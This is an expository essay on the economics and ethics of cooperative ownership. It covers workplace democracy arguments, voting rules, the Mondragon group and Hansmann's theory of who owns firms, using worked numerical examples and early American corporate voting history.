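The moral case for one member, one vote is mostly about workers. The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it is also justified in governing a firm. Managers make rules that employees have to follow, and can dismiss people who break them. Most of us think that people who have to obey a state's collective decisions should have an equal say in making them. Anyone who accepts this for states but rejects it for firms needs a relevant difference between the two.

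Landemore and Ferreras (2016), in *In Defense of Workplace Democracy*, defend the same comparison against six objections. González-Ricoy (2014), in *Firms, States, and Democracy*, gives it a more qualified defence and applies it to two common complaints. One is that employees lack the expertise to run a firm. Most citizens couldn't run a finance ministry either, so they elect representatives who appoint people who can. The other is that only those who supply the capital should have a say. Few people would now accept the equivalent rule for a state, that only those who pay for it should vote.

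Critics reply that firms and states differ in relevant ways. Unlike a firm, a state can use physical force against people who disobey, and its authority covers nearly all of a person's life. Most importantly, people do not choose where they are born and often find it hard to emigrate, whereas employees choose to sign a contract and can resign. On this view, the contract gives managers all the authority they need.

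Supporters answer, first, that being able to leave doesn't normally cancel a claim to a vote. People can move to another town fairly easily, but hardly anyone thinks towns should stop holding elections. Second, they argue that quitting a job can be harder than moving house, particularly for people with specialised skills or a visa that depends on their employer.

The second answer, from David Ellerman, concerns consent. He argues that people cannot validly sign away some things. A contract to become a slave is void even if the person agreed to it freely. Ellerman thinks the employment contract has a milder version of the same defect, because workers remain responsible for what they do. An employee who helps commit a crime on a manager's orders is still guilty, so Ellerman concludes that workers cannot really hand their decisions over to an employer.

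The comparison with slavery proves less than Ellerman wants, since an employee can resign and the law limits what an employer can demand. The example of the town is harder to answer. It suggests that workers should have some say in how a firm governs them, but it doesn't show that they should have all the votes. They could elect some of the directors or veto workplace rules.

The argument is weaker still for customers. A shop does not tell its customers what to do, and they can usually go elsewhere. Customers of a region's only electricity supplier have a better claim, mainly because the supplier can overcharge them, but regulation might fix that without giving them votes.

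### Why members do not overcharge themselves

The economic case for member control rests on incentives rather than on any right to vote. An investor who owns a firm with little competition profits by charging customers more. Customers who own the firm gain nothing from overcharging, because they pay the extra themselves and get it back as a rebate.

Suppose a village has 100 households and one internet provider. Each connection costs $40 a month to supply. Half the households would pay up to $100 for it and the other half up to $60. (Fixed costs don't affect the comparison.) If an investor owns the provider and has to charge everyone the same price, charging $60 makes a monthly profit of $2,000, while charging $100 loses half the customers but makes $3,000, so the investor will choose $100. Fifty households then go without a connection that each values at $20 more than it costs to supply,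 a waste of $1,000 a month. If the households own the provider, they all prefer a price of $40, and everyone gets connected.

The same reasoning applies to farmers who can sell to only one dairy, which could underpay them, and to workers with only one possible employer. In each case, ownership protects only the people on one side of the deal. Farmers who own a dairy, for example, would still like to charge customers as much as possible for cheese.

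### Raising capital and bearing risk

A cooperative's members have little reason to put in more money than they must. A member with $10,000 to spare could put it in the cooperative for a capped return and no extra votes, or buy shares in a company for a proportionate part of its profits and some votes. Outside investors have even less reason to invest, because they don't benefit from the cooperative's services. The Alliance's fourth principle lets cooperatives raise external capital only on terms that preserve members' democratic control. Cooperatives therefore rely heavily on retained profits, compulsory contributions and loans. These may be enough for a shop that grows slowly, but relying on them is a serious problem for a business that has to spend a lot before it earns anything.

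Members may also undervalue investments that pay off after they leave, which economists call the horizon problem. Suppose an investment would cost each farm in a cooperative $1,000 and save it $200 a year for ten years. A farmer who plans to retire in three years would pay $1,000 to save $600, so has a financial reason to vote against it, even though the investment returns twice its cost. A shareholder leaving after three years could sell their shares to someone who would pay for the remaining seven years of savings.

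*The horizon problem reconsidered* agrees that paying departing members the full value of their stake would solve the problem, but argues that in practice the majority will set the exit payment in its own favour. If most members are staying, they can underpay those who leave and keep the returns on money the leavers put in. If most are about to leave, they can overpay themselves at the expense of those who stay. Either way, the majority gets more than its fair share of the returns and so approves too many investments. On this account, cooperatives with a horizon problem invest too much, whereas the usual prediction is that they invest too little.

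Worker cooperatives also concentrate risk. A shareholder can own a small piece of hundreds of companies, but a worker usually has only one job. If workers also keep their savings in the firm that employs them, a single failure can cost them both. This may make them too cautious about risks that a diversified investor would happily take. (Caution has advantages when a failure would also hurt people outside the firm, but members will be cautious only about risks to themselves.)

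Members of a large cooperative have as little reason to study the accounts and vote as small shareholders do. Because nobody can take over a cooperative by buying up its votes, its managers may be safer in their jobs than those of a company with equally passive shareholders.

### When members disagree

The difficulties above would arise even if all members wanted the same thing. Hart and Moore (1998), in *Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership*, consider members whose preferences differ. They compare a nonprofit cooperative, in which consumers have one vote each, with a firm in which one outsider has all the control and all the residual earnings. They assume that people have private information about their own preferences, which prevents them from bargaining their way out of a bad decision.

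In a majority vote on how much of something to have, the winning side includes the median member, the one in the middle when members are ranked by how much they want. The median member can want much more or much less than the average. Suppose a dairy cooperative with 100 farms is considering a new milk collection system that would cost $100,000, or $1,000 per farm. The system would be worth $500 to each of the 60 small farms and $3,000 to each of the 40 large ones. The total benefit is $150,000, which exceeds the cost, so the cooperative should buy the system. But each small farm would lose $500 after paying its share, so the small farms vote it down by 60 to 40.

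A majority can also approve something wasteful. If 60 farms would gain $1,200 each and the other 40 would gain $200 each, the proposal passes even though it costs $100,000 and the total gain is $80,000.

The large farms could in theory pay the small ones to change their votes on the collection system. The large farms would gain $80,000 in total after paying their share of the cost, and $30,000 would compensate the small farms. But each small farm has a reason to exaggerate its loss, and each large farm has a reason to understate its gain to pay less. Real cooperatives sometimes reach such bargains anyway, through committees or special fees, so the model probably overestimates how often they go wrong.

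An outside owner makes a different mistake by focusing on the marginal customer, the one who is close to leaving, because that customer limits the price. Suppose the village internet provider now has 60 heavy users who value a connection at $110 a month and 40 light users who value it at $100. An upgrade would raise the cost of each connection from $40 to $50. It is worth $30 a month to each heavy user and $4 to each light user. In total, the upgrade is worth $1,960 a month and costs $1,000.

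An investor who charges everyone $100 makes $6,000 a month without the upgrade. With it, the investor could charge everyone $104, or charge $140 and keep only the heavy users, but would make $5,400 either way. The investor therefore turns down the upgrade, even though it is worth nearly twice what it costs. A cooperative would approve it by 60 votes to 40.

Hart and Moore's two main results say when each kind of mistake matters most:

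1. If all members rank the options in the same order, they vote unanimously for the best one, while an outside owner typically chooses badly.
2. If the market is perfectly competitive, an outside owner chooses the best option, while a cooperative typically does not.

Competition disciplines an outside owner because customers can leave, but it does less to discipline a cooperative with lower costs than its rivals. Suppose the village cooperative can supply a connection for $40 a month and its rivals charge $45. A majority can then vote for a service that costs every member $4 a month, even if 60 of the 100 members value it at $5 and the rest have no use for it. The service costs $400 a month and is worth only $300 to the members, so it wastes $100. The other 40 members stay because they still pay less than they would elsewhere. An investor facing the same rivals would not add the service,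 because it would reduce profits.

*The Governance of Exchanges* (1996), an earlier paper by Hart and Moore, applies the same ideas to financial exchanges. They find that a cooperative becomes less efficient relative to an outside owner as competition increases and as members' interests become more skewed. The history of exchanges appears to fit. Herbst (2016), drawing on earlier studies, reports that almost every financial exchange was once a mutual owned by the brokers who traded on it. At first the brokers wanted much the same services, but competition and new technology affected them in different ways.

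Members of worker cooperatives may disagree most about pay. Kremer (1997), in *Why are Worker Cooperatives So Rare?*, models workers who buy equipment together, learn how able each of them is, and then vote on how pay should depend on output. If the median worker is less able than average, the majority votes to redistribute. Suppose five workers produce goods worth $100, $100, $100, $200 and $500 a day. Equal pay would give each of them $200, so the three least productive would gain and could outvote the others. But a worker who produced an extra $50 would keep only $10 of it, so everyone would have less reason to work hard.

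### One member with a thousand times more at stake

The obvious remedy for such conflicts is to give more votes to members who use the cooperative more. *Differentiated voting and membership composition* (Nilsson, 2024) provides some evidence for this from a survey of members and delegates at a large Swedish dairy cooperative. At the time, the cooperative was considering two important measures that would have made it more efficient. Most of the small farmers wanted the delegates to reject both, and Nilsson attributes their influence to equal voting rights.

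In a theoretical model of investment by a farmers' cooperative, Albæk and Schultz (*One Cow, One Vote?*, 1997) find no general reason to expect better decisions when large farms have more votes. The result depends on how votes and costs are divided. For example, suppose ten of a cooperative's 100 farms own 60 per cent of the cows, and an investment would cost every farm $1,000 but bring $5,000 to each of those ten and nothing to the others. One cow, one vote would approve the investment, at a net loss to the members of $50,000, whereas one farm, one vote would reject it.

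Sometimes the cooperative could change how it divides costs instead of how it allocates votes. In the milk collection example, it could charge farms according to how much they benefit, with small farms paying $333 each and large ones $2,000. Everyone would then gain, and the proposal would pass unanimously under either voting rule. This is easy if benefits depend on something the cooperative already measures, such as milk deliveries, but much harder if they depend on what members say they want.

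Neither equal voting nor voting by use works well when one member is far bigger than all the others. Suppose a cooperative has 1,000 members who each use one unit of its service and one member who uses 1,000 units. With one vote each, the big member provides half the business but has about 0.1 per cent of the votes. With votes by use, it has exactly half, so it can block anything and needs only one ally to win every vote. Under equal voting, the big member would have more influence than its single vote gives it, because it could threaten to leave and take half the business with it. But using that threat every time it disagreed would harm everyone.

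A cooperative can compromise by giving bigger members more votes up to a limit. The International Cooperative Alliance, which is a federation, does this. The formula in its *Principal Documents* (2026) gives each of Japan's 15 member organisations between 1 and 12 votes, 126 in total, but a limit of 25 votes per country leaves each with between 1 and 5. A cooperative can also require two majorities, one of members and one of business volume, which would protect both big and small members but let either side block the other.

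### Members who join to win a vote

Open membership also lets a group take over a cooperative by recruiting new members. Suppose a cooperative has $100 million in assets, a $25 joining fee and 10,000 members, of whom 500 usually vote. A group that enrols 501 supporters can outvote those 500 for $12,525, and the supporters may get most or all of that back when they leave. In a company of the same value with one share, one vote, buying half the shares would normally cost at least $50 million. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a sudden rush of new members would probably alert the existing ones, but a cooperative does depend heavily on its members paying attention.

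In Britain in the 1990s, people known as carpetbaggers opened accounts at building societies, which are mutual savings institutions, hoping for a payout if members voted to turn the societies into companies. Some societies responded by making new members agree to give any such payout to charity.

Cooperatives can also defend themselves by making new members wait a year before voting, or by requiring them to do a minimum amount of business first. Indivisible reserves help too, because people who win a vote cannot share out all the assets. The reserves do less to stop a group that wants to change what the cooperative does and has no interest in its money. A cooperative that let people join online would also have to check that each new member was a real person who had joined only once.

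Strict entry rules conflict with the principle of open membership, and existing members can use them to keep out people they disagree with. The Alliance's 2026 draft would allow restrictions that are "reasonable and related to the cooperative's purpose". This would probably permit a waiting period, but somebody would still have to decide which restrictions were reasonable.

### Mondragon

Mondragon, a group of cooperatives based in Spain's Basque Country, is the best-known evidence that worker control can work on a large scale. Its businesses include makers of car parts and machine tools, supermarkets, a university and a bank. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it had sales of €11.3 billion, net profits of €619 million and an average workforce of 71,415. Sales grew by a further 2.5 per cent in the first four months of 2026, according to Co-op News' *Mondragon posts positive 2025 revenue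 and job figures* (2026).

Each member of a Mondragon cooperative has one vote in electing its governing bodies and deciding its strategy. Because members vote within their own cooperative rather than in a single firm with 71,000 voters, it may be easier for them to know what they are voting on and to agree with each other.

The group also has ways of dealing with concentrated risk. Each cooperative pays at least 13 per cent of its profit into a fund that it shares with others in its division, partly to cover losses. A cooperative that runs out of work can move staff to another. These arrangements work like insurance, but they have limits. In 2013, the group stopped supporting Fagor Electrodomésticos, its household appliance maker, which then went bankrupt.

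Mondragon has also found ways to raise money without selling votes. Its bank, Laboral Kutxa, earned about half of the group's profits in 2025 and lends to businesses as well as households. Eroski, the supermarket group, refinanced its debts that year with help from commercial banks, including Santander and Deutsche Bank, and public lenders such as the European Investment Bank. The whole group invested €406 million in 2025, which is a lot for mostly medium-sized manufacturers and shops, but such businesses can grow gradually using their own profits and loans.

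Many Mondragon workers are not members. Eroski has more than 28,200 staff, of whom only 8,336 are worker-members. In the industrial division, 9,708 of 26,975 people work at plants outside Spain, which are generally subsidiaries owned by the Basque cooperatives. There are practical reasons for this. Members have to put in capital and share the losses, and existing members may not want to share control with thousands of new colleagues in other countries. But by Dahl's argument, the roughly 20,000 Eroski staff who are not worker-members have as good a claim to a vote as the 8,336 who are.

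## Hansmann's theory of who owns a firm

Farmers own many dairies, workers own Mondragon's factories, and investors own most other large businesses. Hansmann set out to explain these differences in *Ownership of the firm*, published as an article in 1988 and as a book chapter in 1990. He noted that in the United States, lawyers and accountants mostly owned the firms they worked in, many businesses owned their wholesalers, and several service industries consisted largely of nonprofits. He expanded the explanation into a book, *The Ownership of Enterprise*, in 1996 and restated it in his 2006 chapter.

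A firm can either deal with a group of patrons by contract or belong to them. Patrons who rely on a contract risk bad treatment by whoever owns the firm, and the resulting losses are their cost of contracting. Owning the firm removes most of this cost, because owners gain nothing by cheating themselves. But owners have to supervise managers, reach decisions together and absorb losses, which are the costs of ownership. Every group that does not own the firm still has to rely on contracts. Hansmann argues that ownership tends to go to the group whose ownership makes the total of all these costs lowest.

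### The formula

For a firm with *n* groups of patrons, the total cost when group *j* owns it is

*T*(*j*) = *O*(*j*) + *C*(1, *j*) + *C*(2, *j*) + … + *C*(*n*, *j*)

where

- *O*(*j*) is the cost of ownership when group *j* owns the firm
- *C*(*i*, *j*) is the cost of contracting for group *i* when group *j* owns the firm.

The efficient owner is the group with the lowest *T*. In the simplest version, owning the firm removes all of a group's contracting cost, so *C*(*j*, *j*) is zero.

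A hypothetical manufacturer has investors, workers and customers as its patrons. Investors have a contracting cost of $8 million a year and an ownership cost of $3 million a year. The corresponding figures are $4 million and $5 million for workers, and $6 million and $9 million for customers.

| Who owns the firm | Cost of ownership | Investors' cost of contracting | Workers' cost of contracting | Customers' cost of contracting | Total |
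|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 3 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Workers | 5 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| Customers | 9 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 21 |

Investors are by far the lowest-cost owners in the table. If nobody in the table owned the firm, contracting would cost 18 in total. Investor ownership saves 8 of that and adds 3, for a net saving of 5. Worker ownership saves 4 and adds 5, so the total rises by 1. An owner who was not a patron would save nothing, so the total could never fall below 18. Hansmann uses this to explain why such owners are rare.

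Now suppose the firm drives out its competitors and starts overcharging, so that customers' cost of contracting rises from 6 to *x*. The total cost is 7 + *x* if investors own the firm, 13 + *x* if workers do, and still 21 if customers do. Customers therefore become the cheapest owners once *x* passes 14. This threshold is higher than their cost of ownership, 9, because customer ownership would also give up the 5 that investor ownership saves. So customers should own the firm only if contracting with it is very costly for them.

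In the formula, a group's contracting cost can also depend on who owns the firm. For example, investors might push workers harder than customers would. If workers' cost of contracting is 11 under investors and 4 under customers, and customers' own cost is back at 6, investor ownership costs 20 in total and customer ownership 21. Worker ownership then has the lowest total, 19, even though workers are no better at running the firm than before.

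### What makes contracts costly

The simplest cause is market power, as with the village internet provider. Businesses that buy crops have to be large to be efficient, so they can often underpay small farmers. According to Hansmann, this is why farmers' cooperatives sell a large fraction of the basic crops in rich countries. In the American West, many communities buy their electricity from a cooperative, which prevents monopoly pricing and saves the expense of having a regulator set rates.

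A patron may also start with plenty of choice and lose it after making a deal, which economists call lock-in. Bank of America created the VISA card and licensed other banks to issue it. Once a bank had built a business around the card, it depended on Bank of America's decisions about fees and rules. Banks became reluctant to join or expand on these terms, so Bank of America sold VISA to the banks that issued the card. Patrons who own the firm can accept lock-in willingly. *Investor-owned firms as cooperatives* quotes Hansmann as saying that cooperatives that generate electricity commonly require local distributors to buy from them for 35 years. A distributor would be unwise to promise this to a supplier that could exploit it, but these distributors own the supplier.

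Unequal information causes similar problems. In the early twentieth century, farmers could not easily tell what was in a bag of fertiliser, and investor-owned producers took advantage of this. Farmers responded by setting up cooperatives to make their own.

Bargaining can be wasteful when one side has information the other lacks. Suppose a factory could afford a pay rise of 6 per cent, but its managers tell the workers it can afford only 2. The workers can't check this, so they may strike to find out, and both sides lose money. If the workers owned the factory, they could look at the accounts, and they would receive as profit whatever they were not paid in wages.

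Patrons may also have no credible way to tell the firm what they want. A company might ask its staff how much pay they would give up for a four-day week. Staff have a reason to name a low figure so that they give up less pay. Managers know this, so they may ignore the answers and keep a five-day week even if everyone would be better off with four days. Staff who owned the company would have less reason to mislead its managers, though they might still mislead each other.

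Orts's review of the book, also titled *The Ownership of Enterprise*, lists two further costs. First, long contracts can create risk. Someone who buys life insurance with a payout fixed in dollars is betting with the insurer on decades of inflation. If policyholders own the insurer, they gain as owners whatever they lose as customers. Second, some people find dealing at arm's length unpleasant and would rather work in an organisation built on trust.

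### Why investors need protection

Hansmann considers investors the clearest case of patrons at risk from unequal information. Imagine that a firm's owners put in no money and borrow $100 million, on which they must repay $105 million. They can choose a safe project that returns $110 million or a gamble with an even chance of returning $180 million or nothing. The gamble is worse overall because it returns only $90 million on average. But the owners would make $5 million from the safe project and an average of $37.5 million from the gamble, because the lenders bear the loss if it fails. Lenders who expect this will charge high interest or refuse to lend.

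Short loans would let lenders withdraw at the first sign of trouble, but the firm would then face repeated cash crises. Life insurers were once similarly tempted to gamble with their customers' premiums, but regulation solved the problem. Regulators can assess the risks of an insurer's assets, which are mostly financial investments, and can fairly easily calculate how much it needs to pay future claims. Nobody has found a comparable rule for a car maker or a software company. The usual solution is therefore to make some of the investors owners, so that they choose between the safe project and the gamble themselves.

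This argument explains why suppliers of capital might need the votes more than other patrons do, without assuming that investors are wiser or more deserving. It is weaker for lenders with good collateral, who can take a building or an aircraft if the borrower does not pay.

### What makes ownership costly

Owners have to monitor managers, and some patrons are better placed to do this than others. A shopkeeper who buys from a wholesaler every week soon notices if the wholesaler is badly run. Employees should be good at monitoring too, particularly engineers, foremen and finance staff who see managers' decisions firsthand. Yet employees rarely own large firms, while scattered shareholders often do, despite knowing much less about them. Hansmann concludes that differences in patrons' ability to monitor managers cannot be the main factor in who owns a firm.

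Hansmann also suggests that owners can be useful even if they hardly supervise anyone. Policyholders in the early American mutual insurers had little influence over their managers. But their formal ownership still protected them, mainly because it kept out investors who could have taken risks with the premiums and kept the profits.

Collective decisions are expensive in two ways. Members can vote for something wasteful, as Hart and Moore's model shows, and the process of deciding uses up time and goodwill. Majority voting may not even produce a stable answer. Suppose a worker-owned firm has a surplus to spend and three equally large groups of members:

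- The youngest want higher pay most, then new machines, then pensions.
- The middle group want machines most, then pensions, then pay.
- The oldest want pensions most, then pay, then machines.

Two of the three groups prefer pay to machines, two prefer machines to pensions, and two prefer pensions to pay. Whatever the firm decides, a majority would rather have something else. The members could keep reversing their decision, or whoever sets the order of the votes could choose the outcome.

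Owners also bear risk, the burden of ownership that people most often cite when arguing for investor ownership. Hansmann thinks it matters less than they suppose. Families own most of the grain farms in the United States even though prices swing wildly, each farm needs a lot of capital, and many depend on a single crop. A big company could spread these risks far better, but large investor-owned farms have made little headway. Hansmann thinks this is because a family that owns its farm works harder and more carefully, and that this gain outweighs the risk. Sometimes ownership even reduces risk. A retired couple living on a fixed pension are exposed to rising rents, so owning their flat with a fixed mortgage makes them safer, although it puts most of their savings into one building.

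### Shared interests within the owning group

Of these costs, Hansmann gives the most weight to the cost of collective decisions, which he thinks depends mainly on how similar the owners' interests are. A group with nearly identical interests can own a firm successfully even if contracts would have served it fairly well, but a group whose members want different things will make a poor owner even if it suffers badly under contracts.

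In the table, if customers' cost of contracting is 15, customer ownership has the lowest total cost, at 21 against 22 for investor ownership. But if customers split into factions, and the resulting arguments and bad decisions raise their cost of ownership from 9 to 11, the total for customer ownership rises to 23 and investor ownership has the lowest total cost again. The investors then overcharge customers, who disagree too much to replace them as owners.

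Hansmann's evidence is that owners give up other advantages to keep their interests alike. Most crop-marketing cooperatives handle only one crop. They could spread their risks and use their warehouses better if they sold several, but their members would then disagree about which crop to invest in. Many leading law firms once divided profits among partners strictly by age. This gave a partner no financial reason to bring in more business, but it prevented arguments about who deserved what.

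Law firms also fit poorly with the popular explanation that employee ownership works because people work harder for themselves. In a firm with 100 equal partners, each partner gets only 1 per cent of the profit from their own extra effort. Lawyers are not especially hard to supervise either, since they commonly record their time in six-minute blocks. It would be much harder to measure what an assistant finance manager adds to a large manufacturer, yet employees seldom own manufacturers. Lawyers do, however, have similar work, similar skills and little hierarchy among themselves, and their firms need little capital. Hansmann (1998), in *Employee Ownership Of Firms*, concludes that other forms of ownership usually have the advantage when employees' interests are less alike.

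Thousands of local hardware shops jointly owned the American chains that supplied them, but investors own most fast-food chains, even though both the shops and the franchised restaurants depend heavily on their chains. One dirty restaurant harms every other restaurant with the same name, so a fast-food chain has to be willing to expel outlets that perform badly. Hansmann suggests that owners who regard each other as equals find this very hard.

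On this account, investors' advantage as owners comes from their similar interests and has little to do with skill. Each ordinary share has the same claim on a company's profits, so shareholders mostly want the same thing from the company. Workers may disagree about pay, safety, the location of the factory or the survival of one department. But shareholders' interests are similar only as long as they focus on money and none of them gets private benefits from control.

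It is hard to say how similar owners' interests need to be. Hansmann observes that two or three partners with quite different interests can usually negotiate, but that firms with many owners almost always restrict ownership to one kind of patron. He admits that he has no systematic evidence about how many owners a firm can have before mixed ownership stops working. He also can't tell whether disagreement does more harm by leading to bad decisions or by making decisions harder to reach.

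### Firms without owners

Some patrons face great risk under a contract but cannot realistically become owners. Someone who gives Oxfam $50 for food in a famine cannot tell whether the money bought any food. An investor-owned relief agency could keep most of the $50, and donors who expected this would not give. Donors would struggle to own the agency themselves because they are scattered around the world and many give only once.

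Hansmann argues that nonprofits deal with this situation by having no owner. The people in control are barred from taking the surplus, a rule he calls the nondistribution constraint, so they have less to gain by withholding the food, though they can still be lazy or incompetent. Other writers call this the contract failure theory, because it applies where an ordinary contract gives the buyer too little protection.

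In the earlier example, suppose customers' cost of contracting is 30 and organising them as owners would cost 40. The total cost is then 37 under investor ownership, 43 under worker ownership and 52 under customer ownership. A nonprofit's managers might waste 6 because no owner is watching them, but customers might trust it enough to bring their contracting cost down to 10. Adding 8 for lenders and 4 for workers gives a total of 28, which makes the nonprofit the best choice despite the waste.

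Hansmann applies the same reasoning to some services whose quality buyers cannot judge. A nursing home can save on staff by sedating its residents, and their families may never find out. Ira Ellman objected in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982) that customers and donors are in different positions. He argued that contract failure can help explain organisations that serve donors, but that nonprofits structured around their customers solve a different problem. Hansmann's 2006 chapter partly meets this objection, because it treats donors who cannot see what their money buys as the usual case and nursing homes as an additional one.

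*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) raises the more basic objection that nonprofit managers will provide poor service even without a profit motive, because it saves them effort. Buyers who can't tell good service from bad will not pay extra for quality, so the price falls until only the worst service is worth supplying. The nonprofit form does not help buyers identify honest providers either, because dishonest ones can adopt it just as easily.

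The best reply is that the size of the temptation matters. Suppose the guilt and risk of exposure from cheating are as bad as losing $200,000. An owner who could make $1 million by cheating would do it, while a nonprofit manager who would gain only an easier job, worth $50,000, would not. Hansmann relies on this kind of restraint when he says that pride, professionalism and belief in the organisation's aims guide nonprofit managers. This reply works only if such motives are common and somebody stops managers from paying themselves the surplus as salary. It also does little to answer the point about dishonest founders.

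Nonprofits also run businesses whose customers can easily judge what they buy and so don't need a nonprofit's reassurance about quality. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, point to the foundations that control the brewer Carlsberg and the furniture company IKEA, and they count the trust behind Anthropic as a related case. They suggest that a clear purpose can partly replace supervision by shareholders, by giving managers a goal and attracting employees who believe in it.

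Hansmann explains such companies by saying that their founders left them to a foundation, which then had little reason to sell. A nonprofit can survive indefinitely on a zero return, and its managers would gain nothing personally from selling the business to someone who could run it better. He therefore warns against treating the survival of nonprofits as strong evidence that they are efficient. A study cited by Hwang and Lund found that about 0.9 per cent of for-profit hospitals closed each year, compared with roughly 0.2 per cent of nonprofit ones. This could mean that nonprofit hospitals are more resilient, or that they stay open when they should close.

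Denmark provides better evidence that such companies can work well. In 2006, Hansmann reported that foundation-controlled companies made up half the value of the Danish stock exchange and seemed to perform as well as investor-owned ones. A source that Hwang and Lund cite has since put the share above 70 per cent. But Hansmann adds that the foundation acts as an owner of the company and may want its dividends, so the Danish results don't show how a business would perform if nobody wanted its profits.

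### What the theory assumes

Hansmann's formula identifies the group that could own the firm at the lowest cost, and he relies on competition and deliberate choice to explain how that group becomes the owner. If customer ownership would cost $2 million a year less than investor ownership, customers could buy out the investors at a price that left both sides better off. If they didn't, a new customer-owned firm could offer better terms and take the old firm's business.

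This works only if ownership can move fairly easily from one group to another, and if company law, taxes and regulation do not strongly favour one form. Hansmann thought that both conditions held reasonably well in the United States and roughly in most other rich countries. But Orts notes that Hansmann's book also includes the cost of changing from one form of ownership to another. If organising the customers and completing the sale costs $30 million, and the new ownership saves $2 million a year, the change takes 15 years to pay for itself, and the old owners may well stay.

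The theory also assumes that one can compare very different losses, such as a worker's skills becoming useless, a customer overpaying and a farmer spending an evening in a meeting. Each loss can in principle be valued at what the person would pay to avoid it, but hardly anyone has measured these losses, and Hansmann acknowledges that there is "relatively little rigorous empiricism" on how they trade off against each other.

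### Explaining any outcome after the fact

Because the costs are hard to measure, one can easily make the theory fit any pattern of ownership. If customers own a firm, one can say that contracts served them badly, and if they don't, that they were too divided to own it. Hansmann's method encourages this, since he assumes that existing patterns of ownership are mostly efficient and uses them to work out which costs are large.

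*Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation* (1997) asks why nonprofits are common in education and medicine but not in car repair, although drivers may be just as unable to judge what they are paying for. The reason may well be that a driver can try another garage next time, while a patient may not get a second chance, but an explanation devised after seeing the result does not count as a successful prediction.

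Hansmann's defenders can reply that the causes of some costs can be observed without knowing who owns the firm. When federal disclosure rules and other changes let farmers check what was in their fertiliser, their cost of contracting must have fallen. The theory predicts that ownership would then shift towards investors, and investor-owned producers did regain their dominance. Growth in cooperatives would have counted against the theory. Hansmann's theory can therefore be tested against changes over time, including the historical conversions of exchanges and insurers. It is much less informative about a single firm at a single moment, because people can choose costs that produce the answer they want.

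### Law and access to money

Another objection is that groups often come to own firms through politics or wealth rather than lower costs. Law has plainly affected who owns firms. Until 1973, American doctors had to practise in firms owned by doctors, and when the rule ended, many moved out of partnerships. American tax law more or less rules out the foundation-controlled companies that are common in Denmark. Hansmann says consumer cooperatives were able to grow large in Sweden because, without a competition law, customers had no other protection against cartels.

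Hansmann can accommodate this, as the Swedish case shows, because laws change the costs that determine who owns a firm. Orts reads the whole book as an argument that investors' dominance depends on law, politics, technology and culture. This is a good reply, but it makes the theory's conclusions more modest. A form of ownership may be the least costly only because its beneficiaries lobbied for the law that made it so. Hansmann suspects that senior professionals supported the ban on outside investors partly because it kept out competitors with more money.

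Access to finance raises a harder problem. Suppose workers would otherwise be the cheapest owners of a firm that costs $100 million, but have only $5 million between them. They would have to borrow the other $95 million, and lenders would reasonably fear that workers with so little to lose would gamble with it. Hansmann's theory counts this danger as part of the lenders' cost of contracting, so investor ownership may be cheaper, even though worker ownership would have been cheaper if the same workers had been rich. The theory can therefore be right about which owners are cheapest, but the answer depends on a distribution of wealth that it takes as given.

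### Who gains and who gives orders

The formula adds up everyone's costs, regardless of who bears them. In the first example of the village internet provider, the investor's monthly profit of $3,000 cancels out because the households lose the same amount by overpaying. Only the $1,000 of waste counts.

In *Are cooperatives more virtuous than corporations?*, the philosopher Joseph Heath replies that cooperatives benefit their members much as companies benefit their shareholders, and do little extra for everybody else. He thinks that many people prefer cooperatives because they sympathise more with farmers or customers than with investors. If everyone's interests count equally, there is no general reason to favour one group of owners, and the law should leave people free to choose. A supporter of Hansmann could add that governments can help poor people more precisely through taxes and benefits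 than by changing who owns firms, since some customers are rich and some shareholders are pensioners.

This seems right about money, though an extra dollar usually matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. It is less convincing about power, because taxes can compensate a worker for low pay but don't give her a say over the manager who sets her shifts. Hansmann could count her lack of say as a cost of contracting, as he does workers' sense of detachment from their work. But someone who agrees with Dahl that workers have a right to vote will not accept that the right disappears whenever exercising it costs more than it saves.

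### People who never deal with the firm

Hansmann's formula counts only costs to patrons, the people who buy from the firm or sell to it. Suppose the manufacturer in the table pollutes a river, which costs its neighbours 10 a year if investors or customers own the firm. The workers live nearby and would pollute less, so the neighbours would lose only 3 if workers owned it. Including the neighbours' losses brings the total to 23 under investors, 22 under workers and 31 under customers, so workers would be the best owners. But competition would still favour investors, because the neighbours aren't patrons and their losses don't affect anyone's bargaining over who should own the firm.

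One reply is to hold the firm liable, which can work when the firm can afford to pay for the harm. Hansmann and Kraakman have argued that limited liability, which stops victims from claiming a shareholder's personal wealth, may generally be inefficient when the victims never agreed to deal with the company. If shareholders had to pay for such harm personally, they would have a much stronger reason to prevent it.

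Another reply comes from Hansmann's account of government. He describes a town as a kind of consumer cooperative, in which residents pay taxes, receive services and elect the people who run it. The neighbours therefore already have votes in an organisation that can restrict the pollution, so they may not need votes in the factory. This is the better reply for most everyday harms, but it works only if the people at risk live under a government that can control the firm.

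## How the theory fares against past changes in voting rules and ownership

Corporate history offers many changes on which to test Hansmann's theory, including the shift to one share, one vote. Many early American companies gave large shareholders fewer votes per share than small ones, and some gave every shareholder a single vote.

### Early companies that limited large shareholders

In 1790, Alexander Hamilton, the US Treasury secretary, considered how shareholders should vote in a proposed national bank. He thought one vote per share would let a few big holders combine to run it, while one vote per person would give big holders too little weight. He recommended a "prudent mean" between the two. The Bank of the United States opened the next year with votes on a sliding scale:

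| Shares held | Votes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 30 | 10 |
| 60 | 15 |
| 100 | 20 |
| 200 or more | 30 |

The bank had 25,000 shares at $400 each. Someone with $80,000 in the bank had 30 votes, and so did someone with $1 million.

Scholars have studied such rules closely only in the last two decades or so, according to *Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* (2024). They have many companies to examine. Wright reports in *Early U.S. Business Corporations as Republics* that legislatures chartered over 22,000 businesses by special act between 1790 and 1860.

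In *Social Conceptions of the Corporation* (2006), the historian Colleen Dunlavy explains the limits by how people thought of companies. She compared voting rules in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and argued that people once saw a company as a body of members, much like a town, so votes belonged to persons. American courts started from a similar assumption. In *Taylor v. Griswold* (1834), a New Jersey court held that shareholders had one vote each, however many shares they owned, unless the charter provided otherwise. Dunlavy thinks this democratic idea gradually gave way to a "plutocratic" one, in which votes belonged to capital.

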